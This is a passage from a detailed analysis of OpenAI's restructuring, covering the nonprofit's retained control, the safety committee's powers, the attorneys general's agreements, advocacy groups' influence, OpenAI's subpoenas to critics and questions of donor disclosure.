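| Control of the business | Nonprofit keeps its existing powers | No more than a minority shareholder's rights | Nonprofit appoints directors, can remove them and has approval rights on safety and security |
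| Oversight by attorneys general | As strong as before | Almost none over the PBC | Oversight through the nonprofit, plus reports, meetings and notice |
| Who holds the charitable assets | Independent charities | Existing nonprofit | Existing nonprofit |
| The nonprofit's stake | At least $97.4 billion for all its assets | Reportedly about $30 billion | About $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Profit caps | Keep them, or pay for removing them | Reportedly removed | Removed |
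| AGI | Belongs to the nonprofit | No protection announced | PBC can sell it |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Keep it | Not mentioned | PBC publishes the Charter, but the commitment is not in its certificate |
| Independent majority on the company's board | Keep it | Not mentioned | Required |

The agreement partly met the requests in Not For Private Gain on most of these issues. The stake grew to more than four times the reported figure, but Public Citizen and EyesOnOpenAI won no concessions on their central demand, that someone independent of OpenAI hold it.

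The requirement for an independent majority is weaker than it looks because the PBC's board decides who counts as independent. Paragraph 15 excludes employees, managers and anyone whose relationships could compromise their judgment. Taylor, whom OpenAI counts as independent, runs Sierra, which *OpenAI Report Card* identifies as an OpenAI partner.

### A profitable model that the committee thinks is unsafe

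Suppose OpenAI has a new model that it expects to earn $10 billion in its first year. The model has passed the company's own risk tests, but the SSC believes criminals could use it to shut down hospitals' computer systems and wants six more months of work on safeguards.

Under OpenAI's 2019 structure, the nonprofit managed the business and could have ordered the delay. By 2024 the SSC was a committee of the nonprofit's board. Investors had accepted that the mission came before their returns, so they would have had little basis to sue. If the nonprofit's directors had released the model anyway to make money, the attorneys general could have sued them for neglecting their duty to the public. The nonprofit could also have ordered the company to hire more safety staff or change the design of its next model.

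Under the December 2024 plan, the decision would have belonged to the PBC. OpenAI did not say what would happen to the SSC. If the SSC had become a company committee, its members would have had to weigh the danger to hospitals against the $10 billion, and they could lawfully have chosen the money. The nonprofit could have protested as a shareholder and would probably have held enough shares to sue, but Not For Private Gain found no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a Delaware PBC's public purpose. The attorneys general would have had no special power over the company's decision.

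The final terms let the SSC block the model's release. Kolter should know about the dispute, since he attends the PBC's board meetings and gets its safety information. The committee can require the six months of work even though the model passed its tests. The company's directors are not allowed to object that the delay will cost shareholders $10 billion. If they released the model against the committee's decision, the nonprofit could replace them and sue under its contract with the PBC, and the attorneys general could go to court over a broken commitment.

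An executive could still bring up the money as an argument about the mission, by telling the committee that OpenAI needs the $10 billion to stay ahead of less careful competitors and that a weaker OpenAI could not protect humanity from them. OpenAI made a similar argument to Bonta in May 2025. The rule excludes greed as a reason for releasing the model, but committee members who want to avoid a fight could probably find a reason it allows.

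If the committee gave way, the attorneys general might not find out until the next quarterly meeting, after hospitals were put at risk. To win in court, they would have to show that the directors acted for some reason other than the mission, and honest disagreement about the danger would be a good defence. Not for Private Gain therefore wanted the attorneys general to require the committee to record its decisions in writing as it made them. The memorandum does not mention such records.

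Some evidence suggests that the committee will use its power. At the Musk trial in 2026, Kolter testified that it had formally requested delays to models twice and had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain. But he did not say how long the delays were or what they cost, so his testimony is weak evidence of what would happen with $10 billion at stake.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

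The final terms depend largely on the nonprofit's directors being willing to overrule the PBC, yet nearly all of them also sit on the PBC's board. OpenAI said it wanted to "avoid fragmented governance", and a single group of directors can act faster and with better information than two boards that rarely communicate. But the nonprofit's power to dismiss the PBC's directors is a weak check if its own directors would have to remove themselves.

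Not for Private Gain thought that even honest, well-informed directors would struggle to keep their two roles separate. Like Public Citizen before it, the coalition warned that if directors were loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's special rights would mostly protect them from other shareholders. It also saw a financial conflict, because the nonprofit's warrant rewards rapid growth, which could make the SSC less willing to slow the company down.

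The attorneys general responded to the overlap with two modest requirements. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it, which is an odd choice because the training should teach directors when to oppose the PBC. Within a year, a second director, in addition to the SSC's chair, had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

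California's wording, "at least one current NFP director", suggests that someone already on the nonprofit's board would leave the company's board, and OpenAI described the plan that way. Delaware's summary requires only that two directors in total serve solely on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI reached that number in September 2026 by adding Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist, to the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit then had 11 directors, nine of whom still served on both boards.

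Weissman objected to more than the wording, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was no evidence of the nonprofit "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". He overstated this, because the nonprofit's directors had dismissed Altman in 2023, but the outcome gives their successors little encouragement to try something similar.

### How the attorneys general defended the deal

Jennings said that, after a long and intensive negotiation, OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Her office had hired independent lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to study the deal. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said that his office had spent a year and a half investigating and negotiating, and had won concessions on safety and the use of charitable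 assets. He also stressed that OpenAI would stay in California. That promise has economic appeal, and it also helps to keep a Delaware charity within reach of his office.

Both officials said they would keep monitoring OpenAI. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Not for Private Gain suggested the deal might produce more supervision in practice. The attorneys general have less legal power over the business than they did under the old structure, but regular meetings and specific commitments give them more occasions to use it.

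Their defence of the deal is convincing if the alternative was OpenAI's first plan, but the deal is harder to defend when compared with the old structure. Whitmer called it "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

Jennings's description of the nonprofit's purpose as a "public safety mission" shows that the officials concentrated on safety. The mission is also about who benefits from AGI, which the terms do very little to protect. The nonprofit has lost its exclusive claim to AGI. The PBC can sell it for profit, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's technology, now including AGI, until 2032. The SSC could block an AGI system that it considered dangerous, but it would probably have no grounds to intervene if a safe system made only OpenAI's shareholders rich. Not for Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", though it accepted that nonprofit control of AGI would have been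 hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public.

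## How much the groups changed the outcome

Several groups have claimed some credit for keeping OpenAI's nonprofit in control. LASST tells potential donors that its work "helped convince OpenAI to back off its original restructuring proposal". Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes the coalition as "one of the driving forces" behind California's investigation and OpenAI's change of plan. The Delaware Department of Justice doesn't mention any group, and says OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. All of these accounts need checking, because claiming credit could help the groups raise money and the attorneys general win elections.

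Evidence of the groups' influence would include whether officials and OpenAI acted before or after a group's campaign, whether officials adopted an argument that a group had made first, what the decision-makers said had influenced them, and which demands they granted. None of this can prove influence by itself, because an official who agrees with a letter may have already held the same view, but the order of events can rule out some claims.

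### Who started the investigations

Public Citizen first wrote to Bonta on 9 January 2024, but neither attorney general acted publicly for nine months. Jennings opened her review on 9 October, soon after the press reported OpenAI's plan. In a letter to OpenAI's lawyers, she cited those reports as her reason for writing and asked to see the terms of any deal before it closed, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). Press coverage therefore seems to have prompted Delaware's review.

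The start date of California's investigation is less clear. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI in Regulator Talks to Become For-Profit Company* (2024) reported that OpenAI was in early talks with Bonta's office by 5 November 2024. The office sent written questions on 6 December and asked for answers by 8 January, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). But Bonta said in October 2025 that his office had spent a year and a half on the matter. Taken literally, that puts the start in about April 2024, shortly after Public Citizen's first two letters. Musk also first sued OpenAI that spring and later dropped the case, according to ProMarket (2025). Public Citizen may have helped to start California's investigation, but the date fits Musk's lawsuit equally well.

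EyesOnOpenAI can't have started Bonta's inquiry, because the coalition's members filed their petition four months after his office sent its questions. They may have pushed him to look harder at conflicts of interest. The coalition also says its pressure led to OpenAI's decision "to remain a nonprofit". That misdescribes what happened, because the nonprofit would have survived under the December 2024 plan but lost control of the business.

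### What OpenAI said about the reversal

OpenAI was still defending that plan on 23 April 2025, when Not For Private Gain published its first letter. The company told the Associated Press that any changes would serve the public and that a nonprofit arm would remain. Twelve days later, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Taylor wrote that the board made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and holding constructive talks with the offices of both attorneys general, and Altman gave employees the same explanation (OpenAI, 2025). On 15 May, the company's lawyers told Bonta that the board had made the decision "this month", after consulting civic leaders and both offices.

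These statements are the best evidence the groups have, because they come from the people who made the decision. But a decision made "after" something was not necessarily made because of it, and OpenAI did not name the civic leaders. In its letter to Bonta, OpenAI used "civic leaders" for the petitioners, but also for people who shared its vision and whom its new advisory commission would help it learn from. A company under investigation also has good reason to say that it listened to its investigators and the public.

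The timing suggests that the groups had some influence, since the reversal came less than four weeks after the California petition. However, OpenAI had been dealing with Jennings's office for almost seven months by then, and with Bonta's for at least six. It is more likely that the officials had already objected to the plan in private, and that the April campaigns made it harder for either side to settle for less, than that the board redesigned a $300 billion company in twelve days because of an open letter. Tong's *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan* described the coalition's letter as part of a "firestorm of criticism and legal challenges" that prompted the retreat. That is probably right, but it doesn't separate the letter's effect from that of the other criticism and legal challenges.

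### Arguments and demands

Bonta's office based its December 2024 questions on the clauses that dedicate OpenAI's assets to its charitable purpose. Public Citizen had been making a similar argument all year, but any charity lawyer would start with those clauses, so the similarity is weak evidence that the office got the idea from Public Citizen.

In Delaware, Jennings's office says she focused from the start on putting the safety mission first, keeping the nonprofit in control and treating it fairly. If so, she had settled on Not For Private Gain's main themes six months before the coalition published anything. But her office wrote that account a year later, and the lines Axios quoted from her October 2024 letter are about charitable assets passing to private interests, with no mention of safety or control. Her priorities may have developed during the review, when the groups could have influenced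 them.

The final terms match a group's proposal most closely on the directors' duties. The Not For Private Gain coalition asked for a clause in the new company's certificate of incorporation that would put the mission first. Three days later, OpenAI was still telling Bonta that the directors would balance the mission against other interests. By October, the company had agreed to put such a clause in the certificate for safety and security.

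But the attorneys general had other reasons to care about safety. In September 2025 they told OpenAI they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. In its agreement with California, OpenAI promised to keep reducing risks to teens, which was not one of the three campaigns' main demands.

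People outside the campaigns made some of the same suggestions. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at the University of California, Los Angeles, told ProMarket in May that the nonprofit would need voting rights out of proportion to its shares. The nonprofit got those rights, but several people could claim credit for the idea.

EyesOnOpenAI had large foundations and unions behind it and met Bonta in person, but failed to get the assets moved to an independent charity. Public Citizen asked both officials in September 2025 to reject a $100 billion stake for the existing nonprofit, and a month later they allowed the nonprofit a larger one. Political support evidently wasn't enough to get a demand met when doing so might have required a long court fight. The officials got what they could negotiate and what fitted their existing duties, and might have done the same if no group had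 written to them.

### Other pressures on OpenAI

#### Musk and Meta

Musk's lawsuit is the strongest rival explanation for the reversal. The judge had signalled in March 2025 that she might block the restructuring, and keeping the nonprofit in control reduced that risk. Altman reportedly told journalists that the lawsuit had nothing to do with the change, to which Oreskovic (2025) responded "Sure" in *OpenAI's retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*. The denial is weak evidence, since OpenAI could hardly have said otherwise without helping Musk in court. Encode and the former employees also filed their briefs in the lawsuit, so its effects are hard to separate from theirs.

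Meta wrote to Bonta on 12 December 2024, about two weeks after Musk asked the court for the freeze. It argued that approving the conversion would encourage start-ups that were "notionally charitable until they are potentially profitable", with founders enjoying a charity's advantages until profits were near, according to Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI’s for-profit conversion too*. Meta also warned of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley", according to Reuters' *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit* (2024).

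Meta's letter made a reasonable argument, but Meta competes with OpenAI, and the letter came six days after Bonta's office had sent OpenAI its questions. The letter therefore didn't start the investigation, and it probably did little more than show the office that a large company would also object to a lenient settlement.

#### The officials' own duty

Bonta and Jennings supervise charities as part of their job and would probably have reviewed a transaction of this size even if nobody had petitioned them. Weissman of Public Citizen told The Markup in January 2025 that there was "no way" the deal would go ahead without careful review in California. Any group, including Public Citizen, would therefore find it hard to claim that the review depended on its campaign.

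The officials had a duty to review the deal, but this didn't determine how hard they would bargain. Axios noted that Delaware had a reputation for fairly hands-off regulation of nonprofits. The groups had more room to influence what the officials demanded than whether they reviewed the deal.

#### Microsoft and SoftBank

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement. Microsoft had not approved the revised plan in May 2025, and its final terms covered matters such as its rights to OpenAI's research and a $250 billion order for its cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). The negotiations help explain why the deal took until October and how the parties divided the shares, but they do little to explain why the nonprofit kept control, which OpenAI announced while Microsoft was still bargaining.

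SoftBank's money mattered more because it came with a deadline. According to ProMarket, the New York Times reported that SoftBank could cut a $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025. Earlier investors could demand their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. An attorney general could therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion without winning a lawsuit, if the case was still unresolved in January 2026.

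The deadline gave Bonta and Jennings a lot of bargaining power, and the groups could add to it by making a lawsuit seem more likely. It also gave OpenAI a reason to concede anything its investors didn't mind losing. Altman said the revised plan was "well over the bar of what we need to be able to fundraise", according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI dials back conversion plan, nonprofit to retain control*. If OpenAI lost so little by giving up its original plan, fairly modest pressure might have been enough. It is then more plausible that the groups contributed, though to a less impressive concession.

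OpenAI also had some leverage. Briefly's *OpenAI Finalizes Restructuring With Nonprofit In Control, State AG OKs It* reports that a September 2025 leak to The Wall Street Journal suggested OpenAI's executives were seriously considering leaving California. The first promise in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is to keep both headquarters in the state, which was not a main demand of any of the three campaigns. The preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue, so Bonta evidently had some aims that did not come from the groups.

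### OpenAI's advisory commission and grant fund

OpenAI also responded to civic groups directly. In early April 2025 it announced a commission to advise its nonprofit on philanthropy, and when the California groups filed their petition on 9 April, a spokesman replied by pointing to it (KQED). Six days later OpenAI named the four advisers: Ross, the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, the former newspaper executive Monica Lozano, and Jack Oliver, who had worked on anti-poverty campaigns. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors, ran the commission. It had 90 days to make suggestions, according to Click2Houston (2025).

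Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* reported that month that critics saw the commission as a way to placate opponents of the restructuring. Fortune (2025) also suggested that the commission might have more to do with winning support for the plan than with philanthropy. The choice of members makes this plausible, because Ross and Zingale had both held senior posts at the California Endowment and so came from the same world of California foundations as many of the petitioners. OpenAI then described the commission at length in its letter to Bonta, and told him that it had asked every petitioner for input.

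OpenAI says that more than 500 nonprofits and community experts contributed through the commission's listening sessions. The commission's July report, *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* (Huerta, Lozano and colleagues, 2025), urged OpenAI to strengthen the nonprofit's commitment to its mission, independence, safety and accountability. It also supported continued nonprofit control, which OpenAI had already agreed to. According to Newsday, the commission's advice was not binding. Although the report had urged independence, OpenAI later gave the nonprofit and the company almost identical boards.

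The day after the report came out, OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofit and community organisations (OpenAI's *A $50 million fund to build with communities*). In December 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit gave 208 organisations $40.5 million of it in unrestricted grants, which averaged about $195,000. It later awarded the other $9.5 million and committed another $50 million for 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

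A sum of $195,000 is a lot of money for a small charity, but the fund's first $50 million was less than 0.05% of the nonprofit's $130 billion stake. The fund also did not settle who should control that stake. OpenAI consulted groups about how to give money away, while the petitioners wanted to change who made such decisions. If OpenAI hoped to quiet its organised critics, it failed, since in May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI was still asking Bonta to reopen the deal. Some other charities may have kept quiet hoping for a grant, but that would be very hard to detect.

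### How much credit the groups deserve

The groups probably helped persuade OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control, mainly by strengthening the attorneys general's position. Musk's lawsuit and the investors' deadline probably mattered at least as much. Bonta and Jennings might well have won the same concession without the groups, since they were already investigating and OpenAI gave up little by agreeing.

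Not For Private Gain may have had more influence on the mission-first rule for safety, because it proposed such a clause when OpenAI was still describing a board that would balance competing interests. This is less certain, and records of the officials' negotiations could show that the officials had the idea first. There is little sign that any group changed who holds the charity's wealth. The public evidence does not show whether Public Citizen's valuations increased the nonprofit's stake.

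## Whom the groups speak for, and OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected that some of its critics were working for Musk or another rival. In August 2025, while both attorneys general were still reviewing the restructuring, the company began subpoenaing the critics' documents through Musk's lawsuit. At least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas by mid-October, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The known recipients were Encode, The Midas Project, LASST, the San Francisco Foundation, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the campaign group Ekō, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works on large-scale risks from AI.

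### What a subpoena can demand

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and it can go to people who have no part in the lawsuit. In American federal courts, a lawyer for either side can issue one without asking a judge first, so receiving one doesn't mean a court has decided the sender is entitled to anything.

The documents must be relevant to a claim or defence in the case, which is a fairly low bar, and the effort of finding them must be proportionate to what is at stake. A recipient who thinks a request goes too far can object in writing or ask a judge to cancel it. After a written objection, the sender gets nothing more unless a judge orders the recipient to comply.

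The First Amendment gives advocacy groups some extra protection against subpoenas, because people may avoid a group that has to reveal its supporters and private discussions. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit relied on this to protect internal messages of the campaign for California's ban on same-sex marriage. A subpoena can still succeed if its sender has a good reason and keeps the request narrow.

OpenAI did have a reason to ask about Musk. In April 2025, it had filed counterclaims against him in the same lawsuit, alleging that he was harassing the company (OpenAI, 2025). Proof that he was secretly paying OpenAI's critics could have helped it win those counterclaims.

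### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI subpoenaed both The Midas Project and Tyler Johnston, its founder and only employee. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that a process server knocked on Johnston's door on the evening of 19 August, but he was away and received the two 15-page subpoenas by email. A sheriff's deputy served Calvin of Encode during dinner, and OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode itself.

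Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the requests to Encode. thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a blog post that is fiercely critical of the company, reproduces all nine. Several concern Musk's possible role in founding or funding Encode, and its contacts with him, FLI, Meta or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Others go much further, and cover:

- the name of everyone who had given Encode money, with dates and amounts
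- all documents and messages about OpenAI's governance or structure
- all documents and messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill, "or its potential impact on OpenAI"

Encode was working to pass SB 53, which California's legislature was still debating, so the answers could have shown OpenAI how the bill's supporters were lobbying. OpenAI also asked LASST about AB 501, the bill that would have blocked the conversion, and about SB 1047, an AI safety bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

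Kwon said that asking for "all" documents was standard and that the lawyers on each side would then narrow the request. Lawyers do often start by asking for too much, but a nonprofit with three full-time employees has to find a lawyer to negotiate a narrower request. It is also hard to see how a message about SB 53 that had nothing to do with Musk could have helped OpenAI's case against him.

### How the groups and the court responded

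Encode objected and told OpenAI that it would not hand over any documents, because Musk did not fund it. Calvin told Goldman (2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*) that Encode heard nothing more. But Kwon said Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to respond to other requests. Johnston's lawyer also thought the demands were unreasonable, and by October Johnston had avoided producing everything OpenAI wanted.

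No judge seems to have ruled on OpenAI's subpoenas to the nonprofits. OpenAI could have asked a court to enforce them, but in October Kwon wrote, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side collects evidence.

The court came closest in a dispute over Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI, which he had tried to persuade Zuckerberg to join. OpenAI wanted Meta's documents about the bid. Malay Mail (2025) reported that Meta told the court OpenAI should get them from Musk and xAI, and that Musk's lawyers said OpenAI had already done so. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that at the end of August a magistrate judge, who handles such disputes for the trial judge, postponed discovery on the bid and Meta's role.

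Field quotes a judge who said that month that the court was reconsidering its earlier permission, "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting. The judge was criticizing OpenAI's approach to the bid, and some critics went too far in treating the remark as a ruling on Encode's subpoena. The remark should still have made OpenAI more careful, but on 2 October FLI received a subpoena it called "quite broad", some weeks after its president, Max Tegmark, had received one personally.

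### Costs to the groups and criticism inside OpenAI

The subpoenas took up the groups' time and money even though OpenAI didn't enforce them. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer turned him down, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

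The requests also threatened the groups' sources. The OpenAI Files drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and Johnston said that OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and ex-employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. Some people may have stopped talking to the groups as a result, though that is hard to measure. The groups kept campaigning, but Johnston thought the tactic might have worked on him if he had been "a bit more green".

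It is less clear whether OpenAI meant to intimidate them. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, wrote that he had never heard of a company behaving this way. But he also thought OpenAI might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon then defended the Encode subpoena as "a routine step in litigation". That makes an oversight look less likely, although a company can defend its lawyers' decision without having ordered it.

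Some of the criticism came from inside the company. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He added that OpenAI should not do things that make it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after the attempt to remove Altman, praised some of the company's safety work but objected to "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

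OpenAI has shown little sign of changing its mind about the subpoenas. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, they were still among the things that unsettled nonprofit leaders about the OpenAI Foundation in January 2026. OpenAI's lobbying has moved somewhat closer to its critics' views. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reported that Calvin was "pleasantly surprised" when the company endorsed Illinois's approach to AI regulation, which includes mandatory outside audits. But OpenAI could support audits and still think it was right to subpoena Encode.

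### Were the critics working for a rival?

Kwon gave OpenAI's reasons in two posts in October 2025. He wrote that Encode had sided with Musk in court without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He said other groups, "some of them suddenly newly formed", had then run campaigns that supported Musk's opposition to the restructuring.

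| Group | Its part in the dispute | Known link to Musk or another rival |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Filed a brief supporting Musk's request for a freeze | Indirect, through money from FLI |
| LASST | Helped write Encode's brief | None known |
| The Midas Project | Co-published the OpenAI Files and organised an open letter | None known |
| Ekō | Ran a public campaign to protect the nonprofit | None known |
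| San Francisco Foundation | Helped lead the petition to Bonta | None known |
| FLI | Campaigns on AI risk | Musk is an adviser |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Supported AB 501 | OpenAI alleges one, and the coalition denies taking Musk's money |

OpenAI had the most reason to ask about Encode, the only one of these groups known to have filed its own brief in Musk's case. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later helped with the Not For Private Gain letter, replied that the brief contained information about its funding. That information probably shows who paid for the brief, but not who funds Encode. FLI is one of Encode's funders, according to a news item from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. This connection to Musk is real but weak, because advising FLI is different from controlling its grants. Calvin and Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, both denied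 any tie to Musk.

The case against the others is thinner. Page pointed out that LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had not filed briefs, and that all of them had publicly criticised Musk. He could have added that LASST helped write Encode's brief, so its connection to the lawsuit was closer than he implied. The Midas Project brought in less than $75,000 in 2024. "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," Johnston told Field. (The figure doesn't cover 2025, when the group did much of its work on OpenAI.)

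Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the foundation had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. The foundation also wanted independent charities to receive the nonprofit's assets, and Musk's rival AI company would have gained little from that.

### The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

Ties to Musk are harder to rule out for the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). It focused on OpenAI's conversion and was too new for its tax filings to show who funded it. It backed the bill to block the conversion in February 2025, the same month Musk made his bid.

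According to Tech Report (2025), OpenAI's lawyer noticed that a letter from CANI made arguments similar to Musk's, and asked for a list of CANI's funders and a meeting with its president, Jeffrey Mark Gardner. A spokeswoman denied that Musk had given CANI money and described it as a "grassroots" organisation whose funders included the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who had died the year before.

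Some of OpenAI's evidence was poor. CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, which OpenAI took as a possible sign of a connection to Musk. The Decoder reported that the owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. The bill's timing is also weak evidence, because California legislators have to introduce most of their bills in February, and OpenAI had announced its plan only in late December.

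After trying to subpoena CANI, OpenAI complained to the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying laws. OpenAI's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, alleged "multiple violations of the Political Reform Act", according to KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*. The commission does not appear to have published a finding against CANI.

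A complaint was a better way to pursue the question than a subpoena. Voters have a legitimate interest in who pays for lobbying on a bill, and a public agency can investigate without giving a company the private messages of a group that opposes it. The public evidence doesn't show that Musk funded CANI, but it doesn't rule this out either, because a few donors have been named but no full list has been published.

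### Whether funding affects the argument

If Musk had secretly paid for all of the groups' letters, that would have been a scandal. But it would not have changed California's law on charitable assets or the wording of OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, both of which Bonta and Jennings could check for themselves.

OpenAI sometimes treated similarity to Musk's arguments as suspicious in itself, as it did with CANI. OpenAI (2025) also pointed out to Bonta that Musk was already litigating some of the arguments in the California petition. But anyone who opposed the restructuring on legal grounds would probably start with the same cases and founding documents. Jennings had also filed a brief in Musk's case, and Page joked that he expected her to get the next subpoena.

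A group's funding matters more when officials have to take its word for something, such as what its confidential sources said. It also matters when the group proposes a remedy. A long freeze on OpenAI's fundraising would help its competitors even if it did nothing for the charity, so an official should want to know whether a competitor is paying for the proposal.

### Whether the groups represent the public

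A group that takes no money from OpenAI's rivals may still have no mandate from the public. The signatories of the San Francisco Foundation's petition claimed "a long history of advocating on behalf of the Californian public". Some have a better claim to represent the public than others. Union leaders answer to members who can vote them out, though few members probably joined with OpenAI's structure in mind. Foundations answer to their boards. In a July 2026 article for Fortune, EyesOnOpenAI counted over 50 member organisations. That shows wide support among California's nonprofits but is much weaker evidence of support among Californians, let alone the rest of humanity.

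The AI groups are much smaller. Revanur founded Encode in 2020, at age 15, and Johnston runs The Midas Project alone. His group's open letter asking OpenAI to answer seven questions eventually gathered more than 10,000 signatures, but people could sign it without agreeing with him about anything else.

Some of the petitioners also had an interest that a list of donors would not reveal. They wanted OpenAI's charitable wealth to go to independent charities, and foundations and charities like theirs might receive or distribute it. The petition did not ask for the money to go to its signatories, and their interest doesn't make their argument wrong, but it is a reason for officials to choose any recipients through an open process.

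The groups are better understood as informed advocates with particular views, some of which conflict, than as representatives of the public. They don't need a public mandate to petition an attorney general, who is elected and can ignore them. The public didn't elect OpenAI's directors either, though they also claim to act for humanity.

### Should the groups disclose their donors?

OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, and the groups were trying to change who controlled it. Who funded the groups is a reasonable question, especially since their August 2025 letter demanded transparency from OpenAI. Rivals sometimes fund AI advocacy. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safety rules, and at least $5.5 million that the group passed to election committees came from undisclosed donors, according to itbb's *The Influence Machine*.

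Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argued that disclosure lets the public check and criticise such groups. It noted that Leading the Future, an opposing political committee backed by Brockman, names all its donors, although it also funds a group that probably has undisclosed ones. None of these organisations was among the seven that OpenAI is known to have subpoenaed, but the argument applies to any group that wants to influence public decisions.

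The main argument against full disclosure is that donors may fear retaliation, and the subpoenas made that fear more reasonable. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their largest donors to the state attorney general, even though the names were supposed to stay confidential. Page also argued that nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics.

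OpenAI has not met the standard it set for others. Several people in the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a California child-safety group, were surprised to learn that OpenAI was funding it, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*, which drew on reporting by the San Francisco Standard. Josh Golin, who runs the nonprofit FairPlay for Kids, declined to join after discovering OpenAI's role. He objected to the company setting its own rules for dealing with children, according to Futurism's *Open Secrets*.

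A sensible disclosure rule would apply to both companies and their critics. Groups that campaign on the governance of AI companies could publish their large donors and any money from a competitor, while keeping small donors and confidential sources private. This would have given OpenAI most of the information it said it wanted. Johnston said he would happily have told the company whether Musk funded him if it had asked only that.

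## How the groups have policed the agreement since

The groups have monitored OpenAI's compliance with the October 2025 agreements, though only the attorneys general can sue over a breach and the groups have no right to see the company's internal records. Not For Private Gain announced in advance what it would look for, EyesOnOpenAI sent Bonta new evidence and asked him to act on it, and critics published two assessments of OpenAI's first year. Most of their evidence came from documents others had made public, such as testimony in Musk's lawsuit and a supplier's filing for its own share sale.

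### The tests set in November 2025

In November 2025, Not for Private Gain listed five indicators for judging, over the following year, whether OpenAI was using its new structure to advance the mission. One was whether the PBC gave the nonprofit enough staff and resources to oversee it, particularly through the SSC. The coalition also wanted the attorneys general to check how the PBC's board decided which directors were independent. It warned that public advocates would notice if OpenAI fell short.

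Publishing the tests early made it harder for OpenAI to say that its critics had invented them after something went wrong. But a missed indicator is not necessarily a breach. For example, the memorandum does not require the SSC to have any staff.

### New evidence from the Musk trial

EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta on 6 May 2026, while the trial in *Musk v. Altman* was still going on, and asked him to revisit his deal. According to Economic Security Project, the coalition drew three concerns from the trial evidence:

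- OpenAI's leaders had judged possible structures partly by what they would gain personally.
- OpenAI might not have accounted for all of the nonprofit's assets, and might have used some of them to enrich investors.
- Altman's text messages with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board.

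The coalition asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public. It also asked Bonta to review whether the nonprofit's governance and its compliance with the memorandum protected those assets from conflicts of interest.

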